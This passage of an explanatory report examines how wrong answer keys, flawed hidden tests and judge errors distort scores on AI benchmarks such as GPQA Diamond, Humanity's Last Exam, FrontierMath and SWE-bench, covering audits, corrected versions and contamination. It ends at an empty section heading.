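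These scores make a 74% ceiling for Diamond very unlikely. If 26% of the keys were wrong, then by the score formula from the first section, GPT-6 Astra would have to match at least (0.963 − 0.74) / 0.26, or 86%, of the wrong ones. A model that had memorised the key could do that, and the questions have been public for three years. But it is much more likely that fewer than 26% of the keys are wrong.

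Two later checks suggest the same. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of correct and deliberately flawed solutions, experts reviewed the Diamond questions again. The researchers marked seven of the 198 as unreliable because the experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, an original GPQA specialist had also had doubts. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method to look for suspicious keys and flagged six of 165 Diamond questions. On these questions, weaker models tended to answer almost at random, while stronger ones settled on an option other than the key. The key could be wrong, or the stronger models could have been misled by wrong options that GPQA's writers designed to look plausible. The researchers lacked the expertise to tell which explanation was right.

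If all seven keys that *FindTheFlaws* marked as unreliable are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 191/198, or 96.5%, almost exactly GPT-6 Astra's score. That score doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra matched any of the wrong keys, so someone would have to check its answers to those seven questions.

Models now match the key far more often than the specialists who checked it, but comparing the models' 96% with the specialists' 65% is unfair. Artificial Analysis gives 65% as the experts' accuracy on Diamond, although that figure covers all the questions collected for GPQA, including those excluded from Diamond because specialists disagreed. The specialists' accuracy on Diamond alone would not be a fair baseline either, because the questions were selected using their correct answers. A fair comparison would require new specialists to take the test.

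Even so, the scores are good evidence of capability on this kind of question. Independent specialists confirmed most of the Diamond keys, so a system that matches nearly all of them without having seen them must contain a lot of scientific knowledge. A specialist who spent 15 minutes on an unfamiliar part of their own field was also at a disadvantage against a model trained on text about every part of it.

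### How Humanity's Last Exam was made

HLE has 2,500 public questions, of which 41% are mathematics and the rest range from chemistry to classics. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the others require a short exact answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*, reports that nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

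Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question with a short exact answer qualified only if the models answered it incorrectly, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions qualified.

Each question then received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees, who scored it and suggested improvements. Organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set from the roughly 6,000 candidates that remained. They also kept some questions private to check whether developers were tuning models to the public ones.

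*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes the reviewer instructions, which excused reviewers from verifying a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. Many of the questions would take a specialist far longer to solve. An HLE reviewer could approve a question because the written solution looked plausible, whereas GPQA's specialists had to give their own answer.

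In the first tests, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1, the best OpenAI model tested at the time, scored 8.0%. The *Nature* paper points out that these low scores were partly by design, because the organisers had removed questions that models could answer.

### Why keeping only missed questions collects wrong keys

A model can miss a question because the question is hard or because the key is wrong, and a filter that checks only whether the model's answer matches the key accepts the question in either case.

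Suppose contributors draft 10,000 questions and 5% are miskeyed, so 500 have a wrong recorded answer and 9,500 are sound. The models match the key on 80% of the sound questions and miss the other 1,900. They match it on only 5% of the miskeyed questions, since they would have to give the recorded wrong answer, and miss the other 475. If the organisers keep only the questions the models missed, 2,375 remain, of which 475, or 20%, are miskeyed. The filter alone has raised the share of wrong keys from 5% to 20%.

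In the notation of the first section, the share of miskeyed items after the filter is

*e*(1 − *q*) / [*e*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)]

where *e* is the wrong-key rate among the drafts and *a* and *q* describe the models used as the filter. Better models make the problem worse, because they remove more of the sound questions:

| Share of sound drafts the models get right | Sound questions kept | Miskeyed questions kept | Miskeyed share of the final set |
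|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 475 | 9% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 475 | 20% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |

These rates are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for HLE's drafts. The models blocked roughly four out of five attempts, which is close to the middle row, but contributors could revise a question and try again, so one question could account for several attempts. The prizes gave them a reason to keep trying. Retrying may also have added errors, because a contributor who keeps changing a question until every model fails may stop at a version that is no longer sound.

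Expert review can remove some of the miskeyed questions. If reviewers caught half of the 475 and rejected no sound questions, the miskeyed share would fall from 20% to 11%. The five-minute rule matters because the number they catch depends on how carefully they check the answers.

GPQA Diamond's main filter lowers the wrong-key rate instead. If each specialist independently matches the key on 75% of the sound questions and 10% of the miskeyed ones in the same 10,000 drafts, both match it on about 5,344 sound questions and 5 miskeyed ones. The wrong-key rate then falls from 5% to 0.1%. In practice it would fall less, because two people who learned from the same textbook can share a misconception. Diamond's other requirement, that most outsiders fail the question, raises the rate only slightly, because the outsiders failed most sound questions anyway.

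### The FutureHouse audit

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse used its own literature agent, Crow, to compare the answers and explanations for the 321 questions without images with published research. Independent specialists also reviewed questions. About 30% of the recorded answers conflicted directly with peer-reviewed papers, about 50% had support, and about 20% depended on how one interpreted the question.

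One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The recorded answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that theory predicts it would be a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't include it. The question is arguably a riddle about the date rather than a test of research knowledge.

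Another question is how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment. The key's answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the US pharmacy standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately. They also found slides on a state pharmacy board's website that could lead a reader to the one-hour answer. A system that read the standard as FutureHouse did would be marked wrong.

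The evidence against the key was thinner for a question about what adult snakeflies eat. The key lists nectar, and the contributor's explanation mentions several papers that recorded snakeflies feeding on it. FutureHouse found papers about nectar feeding in related insects but none in snakeflies. Not finding a paper is a weaker reason to reject an answer than finding one that contradicts it, since the observation may be in a source that is hard to search.

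FutureHouse attributed the errors to the rule that models had to fail each question, which it thought had encouraged trick questions that confused even their writers. The selection effect would produce extra errors even if every contributor had avoided tricks. The audit covers only two subjects, so its 30% can't be applied to the whole exam. Many of HLE's questions are in mathematics, where an answer doesn't depend on published observations. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing what its agent could do. It released the questions that passed its checks as a smaller set, as The Decoder also reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

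### The organisers' reply

Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They had experts review HLE questions again and found a disagreement rate of 15.4% overall and about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. They described this level of disagreement as typical of difficult benchmarks written by experts, and noted that doctors often disagree about complex health questions. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to keep updating.

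Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's figure comes from how many objections it takes to flag a question. When Phan and colleagues counted every question that at least one reviewer objected to, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method, their rate on the same set rose from 18% to 25%. The two teams also looked at somewhat different questions, so their rates could easily differ by a few points even under the same rule.

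Under either rule, the disagreement rate can be higher or lower than the share of wrong keys. The reviewer may be wrong, as GPQA's specialists admitted they were in a quarter of their mismatches. Reviewers may also overlook a wrong key if the written solution is persuasive. But both teams found problems in a far larger share of questions than the later checks of GPQA Diamond did, as one would expect from the two filters.

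A smaller check in physics found an error rate close to the organisers' overall figure. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 HLE physics questions that require several steps of reasoning, and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. The researchers reported the errors to HLE's organisers. Their sample left out multiple-choice questions, questions with images and simple recall, so the rate may differ for the rest of HLE's physics questions.

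### A corrected version

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Most of the team work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside specialists first assessed each question, its answer and its explanation. Several models also tried each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. In-house experts then decided whether the question could stay unchanged. If not, two independent teams of specialists each proposed a repair, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them.

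| Outcome | Questions | Share of HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. A revision could fix the question, the answer or the explanation, so the shares do not mean that three quarters of HLE's keys are wrong. Ten of the team's 19 categories of defect concern only the explanation, and a faulty explanation doesn't affect a model's score if the final answer is right.

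Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected version. On items where the original question or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If the corrections to those items produced the whole gain, such items would make up about a quarter of the test, since dividing the midpoints of the two ranges (8.5 / 35) gives about 0.24. This estimate is rough because the overall gain may also depend on how the uncertain questions were handled in the comparison.

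Some of the gain may come from how the team made the corrections. Models' answers helped identify which questions needed attention, and models suggested some of the repairs. Experts made every final decision, but using models this way tends to raise their scores, as with MMLU's keys. Some of the gain may also come from clarifying the questions, which can make them easier.

Wrong keys also reduce the room for improvement left on HLE. AI Stats, a site that collects developers' own figures, lists 64.7% as the highest score up to June 2026, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with tools. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, the ceiling is 84.6%, which leaves about 20 points instead of 35. If a quarter of the items are defective and a correct system loses all of them, the remaining room is closer to 10 points. Both figures are uncertain, since a system can still match the key on some defective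 items. Even so, a developer who treats every lost point on HLE as a model error will spend a lot of time on questions that the model got right.

### When the experts or the literature disagree

Some questions have several defensible answers, but the key contains only one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* describes an HLE question about Basquin's law, which relates the repeated stress on a material to how many load cycles it survives. Solving the question requires a value for the maximum number of cycles. The key assumes 10 million, but engineers use 1 million as a standard value just as often. A model that uses 1 million and calculates correctly still loses the point, because the key is based on the convention that one engineer happened to use.

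The writer can avoid this by stating the convention in the question. In an HLE question on Psalm 104, the task is to identify which syllables end in a consonant sound, according to recent research on the Tiberian tradition, a medieval way of pronouncing Biblical Hebrew. The question names four scholars whose work it refers to. Someone who disagrees with those scholars can still answer correctly, because the question is about what their research implies. Similarly, under HLE's guidelines, contributors were to tie legal questions to the law as of 2024.

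Naming a source or a date makes the key easier to defend, but it also changes what the question tests. A lawyer who knows only the current law could fail a question about the law in 2024. "Recent research" will mean something different in ten years, and a model that answers from newer work may then be marked wrong. Zhai and colleagues have a category for questions that later theoretical results have made invalid, so a key can become wrong even if its writer made no mistake.

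Consulting more experts does not always resolve doubts about a question. Zhai and colleagues left a question in the uncertain group if experts still disagreed, if the answer depended on unusual assumptions, or if checking it required sources or knowledge they didn't have. They tried to repair questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could verify an answer objectively. Each of the 689 uncertain questions has a note on why it is uncertain and what kind of specialist might resolve it, so evaluators can report scores on them separately.

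## Mathematics problems with computed answers: FrontierMath

Mathematics seems to avoid the disputes that left hundreds of HLE questions unresolved. If a problem defines its terms and asks for a number, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste or on later papers. Epoch AI's *AI in math* makes the common argument that few fields test AI reasoning as clearly, because a program can check the answers. A system should then match the answer key if and only if it can solve the problem, so measuring agreement would also measure capability.

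This assumes that whoever wrote the problem got the answer right. In June 2026 Epoch AI announced that it had found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics.

### How FrontierMath works

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, and OpenAI paid for the work. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) explain in *FrontierMath* that each problem had to be new and unpublished, so that no model could have read the solution. The answers are large integers, matrices or symbolic expressions, and someone who hasn't done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing one. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for mistakes and ambiguities.

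The original benchmark had 350 problems. The 300 in Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate level to small research projects for an advanced graduate student, and the 50 in Tier 4 are research-level. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the 350 private.

A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short function that returns its answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, regardless of the model's reasoning.

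These rules simplify the score formula from the first section. A model can hardly match a wrong key by luck. Unless it has seen the key or repeats the writer's mistake, its wrong-key match rate *q* is close to 0, which leaves

*S* = (1 − *e*)*a*

Wrong keys on FrontierMath therefore do little except take points away from models that solved the problem.

### From one error in twenty to 42%

When FrontierMath was released, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*, a wiki summary of the technical paper, describes a sample of 35 problems. Two had wrong recorded answers, six lacked an assumption, and two were too easy to guess. The published estimate probably counts only the two wrong answers (6% of the sample). Including the problems with missing assumptions would raise the share to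 as much as 23%.

Even for wrong answers alone, 35 problems are too few for a precise estimate. With two errors in 35, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 1% to 19%.

By October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) put the original estimate of the error rate at 7%, counting badly ambiguous problems and faulty checking programs as well as wrong answer keys. Epoch AI assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious, although it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

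On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, and held back new scores until people had reviewed the problems thoroughly. It released version 2 on 12 June.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share corrected or removed | Problems left |
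|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

A third of 350 is about 117, and the final count was 147, so between May and June the review added more problems to the list than it cleared.

### What was wrong with the problems

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a newsletter commentary on the update, mentions lost signs, counts off by one, and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code. It also reports that GPT-5.5 helped find many of the errors. The commentary is a secondary source and does not give the number of errors of each kind.

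Two earlier corrections show how such errors affected scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records in its changelog that Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. The grading program for one problem had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2, so each had lost a point. The other problem was misstated. Epoch AI gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it.

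The same changelog describes a misstated problem in the public set. Several models answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the question as written. The answer key evidently had the answer to the question the writer had meant to ask.

Another public problem, on a conjecture by Emil Artin about prime numbers, had a formula that made no sense. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this was the first example Epoch AI published, yet apparently nobody had reported the mistake. The problem's author confirmed the mistake.

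If a mistake can go unnoticed in the set's most visible problem, it can easily go unnoticed in a private one. Keeping problems secret protects them from contamination, but it also prevents checks by outsiders, who found many of MMLU's errors. A specialist may need hours or days to solve one of these problems. A reviewer who only reads the written solution, as HLE's reviewers could, may easily miss a sign error.

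### What happened to the scores

According to Epoch AI, all models scored higher on version 2, and their ranking stayed similar. GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 reportedly rose from 35% to 73%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led when version 2 was released, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89% on Tiers 1–3 and 83% on Tier 4.

The simplified formula can help estimate how far the old scores understated capability. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the old Tiers 1–3 as 50%. If every error later found in those tiers had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, *e* would be 0.43 and the model's accuracy on sound problems would be 0.50 / 0.57, or about 87%. The true figure is probably lower, because a flaw in the wording doesn't always change the answer, but it is likely well above 50%.

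The errors may also have looked like a limit on what models could do. In October 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. The model solved 29% of them on the first run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

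Pooling all runs of every model raised the number of problems solved to 165, or 57%. Epoch AI estimated that these models would solve no more than 70% even with unlimited attempts. Allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that the models probably could not solve the remaining 20%.

Version 2 left 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 unchanged, which is also 57%. The exact match is a coincidence. Models had probably solved some of the problems that Epoch AI later corrected, and some of the sound problems were too hard for models in 2025. But a problem with a wrong answer key looks impossible, because correct answers to it are marked wrong. Wrong keys therefore collect among the unsolved problems, as they do in a benchmark that keeps only the questions models fail. They probably caused a good part of the plateau.

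Because models helped with the review, the new scores could be somewhat too high, as with MMLU's corrected keys. GPT-5.5's reported rise on Tier 4 is large enough to raise this concern. It solved 35% of the 48 private problems in version 1, or 17 problems, and 73% of the 41 in version 2, or about 30. Removing faulty problems can't increase the number solved, so GPT-5.5 must have solved 13 more, although Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in this tier. It must have solved nearly all the corrected problems, some unchanged ones that it had missed before, or both.

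If it solved nearly all of them, the review probably found errors mainly in problems that models can solve. A model that can't solve a problem is less likely to notice that its answer key is wrong, so some of the problems that Fable 5 still misses may also have wrong keys. It is less likely that the corrections simply favour the auditor, because people can check a corrected calculation line by line, and the model that came first was made by a different company from GPT-5.5.

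### OpenAI's access to the solutions

OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in the old Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI holds back the rest, so it can compare a model's results on the two groups. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't have. The difference is not statistically significant, and if OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, one would expect a higher score on the problems it had.

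The wrong answer keys provide a second check for memorisation, because a model that had memorised the wrong answers would have lost points when Epoch AI corrected the keys. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, reportedly gained points instead. This makes it unlikely that the model was reproducing memorised answers, though training on similar problems could still have helped it.

A correct answer also doesn't show that a model did the mathematics the writer intended. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Looking up a useful result is a normal part of research, but the problem then measures something easier than its writer planned.

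### When the judge makes the mistake

FrontierMath requires answers in a form that a program can compare. Many other mathematics benchmarks accept answers in ordinary notation, so the grader has to recognize when two different expressions are equal, such as (2*n*)! / (*n*!)² in the key and "2*n* choose *n*" in a model's answer. Benchmark makers often use a judge model to decide whether the answer matches the key.

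Omni-MATH-2, released in January 2026, shows how often a judge can misgrade answers. It is a corrected version of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems. The researchers edited 647 problems (14.6%) and tagged 247 (5.6%) as non-standard, leaving 4,181 suitable for scoring against an exact answer. They then tested five leading models on those problems and had both Omni-Judge, the original benchmark's judge, and GPT-5 mini grade the same answers.

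The choice of judge changed both the models' scores and their ranking. When people reviewed a sample of the judges' disagreements, they found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of them. That figure covers only disagreements, so it is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. Most answers may be easy to grade, and the sample excludes any cases where both judges made the same mistake. But the judges disagreed more often on harder problems, which separate strong models from each other.

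A judge that rejects correct answers lowers the score ceiling further. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong and the judge also rejects 5% of the correct answers to the other problems. A model that solves every problem then scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Correcting the keys would raise that only to 95%.

### Open problems and machine-checked proofs

A benchmark does not need an answer key if someone can check a solution without already knowing it. For example, a problem can ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to test, such as a graph with certain properties. Epoch AI does this in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of problems that no mathematician has solved, and writes a separate program to check solutions to each one. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a solution counts in the headline results only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

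These programs can contain errors too. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution. Epoch AI also estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems are unsolvable because the object they ask for does not exist. Most open questions in mathematics don't fit this format because they ask for a proof of a general statement.

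FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures, posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The statement and the argument are both written as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before. A second program, Comparator, checks that the model proved exactly the statement it received, without adding assumptions or redefining terms.

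Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the others solved none. Both solutions were new mathematics, and because they were proved in Lean, nobody had to know the answers beforehand to confirm that they were correct. Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as since solved, with or without AI. The models it had tested by late October had training data too old to include those solutions, but future models may be trained on them.

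A capable model can still score low on this test. It may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument depends on known theorems that nobody has yet added to Lean's library, because the model then has to prove those too.

### What people still have to judge

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, so a person has to make sure that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the Lean version omits "greater than 2", the statement is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. A model could disprove it in a few lines, and Lean would rightly accept the proof. A mistake like this gives a model credit for a problem it hasn't solved, whereas a wrong answer key on FrontierMath makes a capable model lose a point.

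Volunteers and researchers had already written Lean statements for 50 of the 68 conjectures, in a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, compared each with the original. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges that errors may remain.

The original question can also be ambiguous. In another project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. One of the nine concerned the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several technical definitions. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. The proofs are valid, but mathematicians have to decide whether they answer Erdős's question.

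They also have to decide which results are worth having. Bloom chose the 68 problems because he thought a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and he calls the choice very personal and subjective. Seven are about Sidon sets, a favourite topic of his. He had previously criticised using his website's problems as a benchmark, partly because many of those that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. But he calls AI's solutions to three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, a watershed.

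First Proof, a separate project, had thirty expert referees review 39 proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose by four AI systems working on ten problems. The referees considered novelty and clarity as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions, as journal referees do. For seven of the problems, at least one proof received a passing grade. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these judgments are subjective and that referees have to repeat the work for every new system.

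## Code judged by a project's own tests: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Checking code takes less work than refereeing proofs, because anyone can rerun a project's tests with almost no effort. SWE-bench grades AI systems with tests that developers wrote for their own projects.

Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. AI companies mostly reported scores on a subset of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, and later on a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. All three use hidden tests as their reference data. The projects' developers wrote most of these tests to confirm that one particular change worked, but the benchmarks use them to judge other changes that might also work.

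### How a resolved issue becomes a task

Projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, keep public lists of bug reports and feature requests, called issues. A developer who resolves an issue submits the change as a pull request, often with new tests. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge it into the official code.

Each SWE-bench task uses a resolved issue and the code as it was just before the fix. A model receives that code and the text of the issue, but not the developer's fix or the tests. It writes a change, called a patch, and a program runs two sets of tests on the result. The first set fails on the old code and passes after the developer's fix, so it checks whether the problem is gone. The second set passes before and after the fix, so it catches damage to other features. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test in both sets.

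Suppose a room-booking program crashes when someone enters a past date. According to the issue, the program should refuse such dates with an error message. The developer creates a function called `is_past` and chooses the message "Date is in the past". The hidden tests call `is_past` with a date from last year and check for that exact message.

| Fix | Does it refuse past dates? | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
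| Checks the date in the existing booking function and shows "You can't book a past date" | Yes | Fail |
| Creates `is_past` and shows "Date is in the past" | Yes | Pass |
| Creates `is_past` with the same message, but compares only the years | Only dates from earlier years | Pass |

The first fix meets every requirement in the issue, but it fails because it has no function called `is_past` and its message is worded differently. The third fix still accepts a booking for an earlier month of the same year, but it passes because the tests check only one date.

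### Screening by developers in 2024

OpenAI suspected that many SWE-bench tasks were unfair, and worked with the benchmark's creators to remove them. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI reports that 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on whether the tests might reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to exclude a task.

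This strict rule excluded 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers flagged 61.1% for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue only pointed out that the code ignored a setting. The tests required a warning with an exact two-sentence text that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from those that remained. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that unfair tasks had lowered the original scores.

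### What OpenAI found in February 2026

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, only six points higher than half a year earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

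They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the developer's implementation. One task was to make pylint, a program that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so any solution without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one pull request had resolved three issues about the same mathematical function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

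The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, even if the other 362 have no flaws. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5 to 10%. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that a strong model keeps missing are the most likely to have faulty tests, as with the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. A model that failed those 82 tasks and solved every other task would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

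### How memory makes up for missing details

Some models solved tasks whose tests should have been nearly impossible to pass. OpenAI counted 31 that GPT-5.2 had solved. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

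SWE-bench's issues and fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data. To look for this contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, while a judge model rated how much their answers revealed. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks, and Claude reproduced a developer's code comment word for word. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have leaked them, so a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized.

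Contamination does more harm when the tests are flawed. On a sound task, a model that has never seen the fix can still work it out from the issue. But when a test requires a name or message that the issue doesn't state, even a skilled model may fail unless it has memorized the fix.

Two equally skilled models might each solve 90% of the 418 tasks outside the 82 that OpenAI identified as flawed, or 376 tasks. If the first has memorized enough to pass half of the flawed tasks, it passes 417 in total and scores 83.4%. If the second passes only four of them, by guessing, it scores 76.0%. The 7.4-point gap comes entirely from memorization. As models get better at the sound tasks, more of the difference between their scores can come from the flawed ones.

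OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### Rerunning failed patches on looser tests

When a patch fails a test, either the patch or the test could be at fault. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, changed the tests to try to find out which. They first had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judge whether a reasonable correct fix could fail. On tasks that earlier reviews had already classified, both models flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. They then flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. The 30 best entries on the public leaderboard solved, on average, 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

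Claude then rewrote the tests for flagged tasks to accept other reasonable fixes. The new tests still had to reject the original faulty code and accept the developer's fix. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, 61% passed the new ones.

Looser tests also let some bad patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests of tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and a closer look at four of those tasks showed patches that fixed the reported case but missed a related one. They therefore treat their correction as an upper limit. It would credit each leading entry with another 33 to 60 tasks.

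SWE-ABS, a study they also cite, added stricter tests, which rejected about 20% of the patches that the same 30 entries had originally passed. That is about 75 of the roughly 373 tasks an entry solves on average, while the median gain from looser tests was at most 45. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so the total score may be roughly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. But they don't cancel equally for every entry. Stricter tests changed the rank of all 30, and looser tests changed the rank of 28.

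### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder to solve and memorise. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. The developers' fixes change 107 lines in four files on average, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two changed lines. The public tasks come from 11 projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified versions to share them on the same terms. Scale AI expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. Another 276 tasks use private code it bought from startups.

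To make the tests fairer, people rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of functions the tests would call. If a test checks the exact wording of a message, for example, the requirements are supposed to include that wording. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Some of the removed text may only have helped the model understand the task, but the size of the drop suggests that the tests depend heavily on details an ordinary issue would leave out.

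Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. That rise overstates how much the models improved. The 23.3% matches a result for GPT-5 at medium effort with spending capped at $2 per task. At high effort, the same model scored 25.9% under that cap and 41.8% in Deng and colleagues' main results. Scores also depend on the software that lets a model read files and run commands. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% with a plain command line and 50.7% with OpenAI's Codex software.

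### Two audits of SWE-bench Pro

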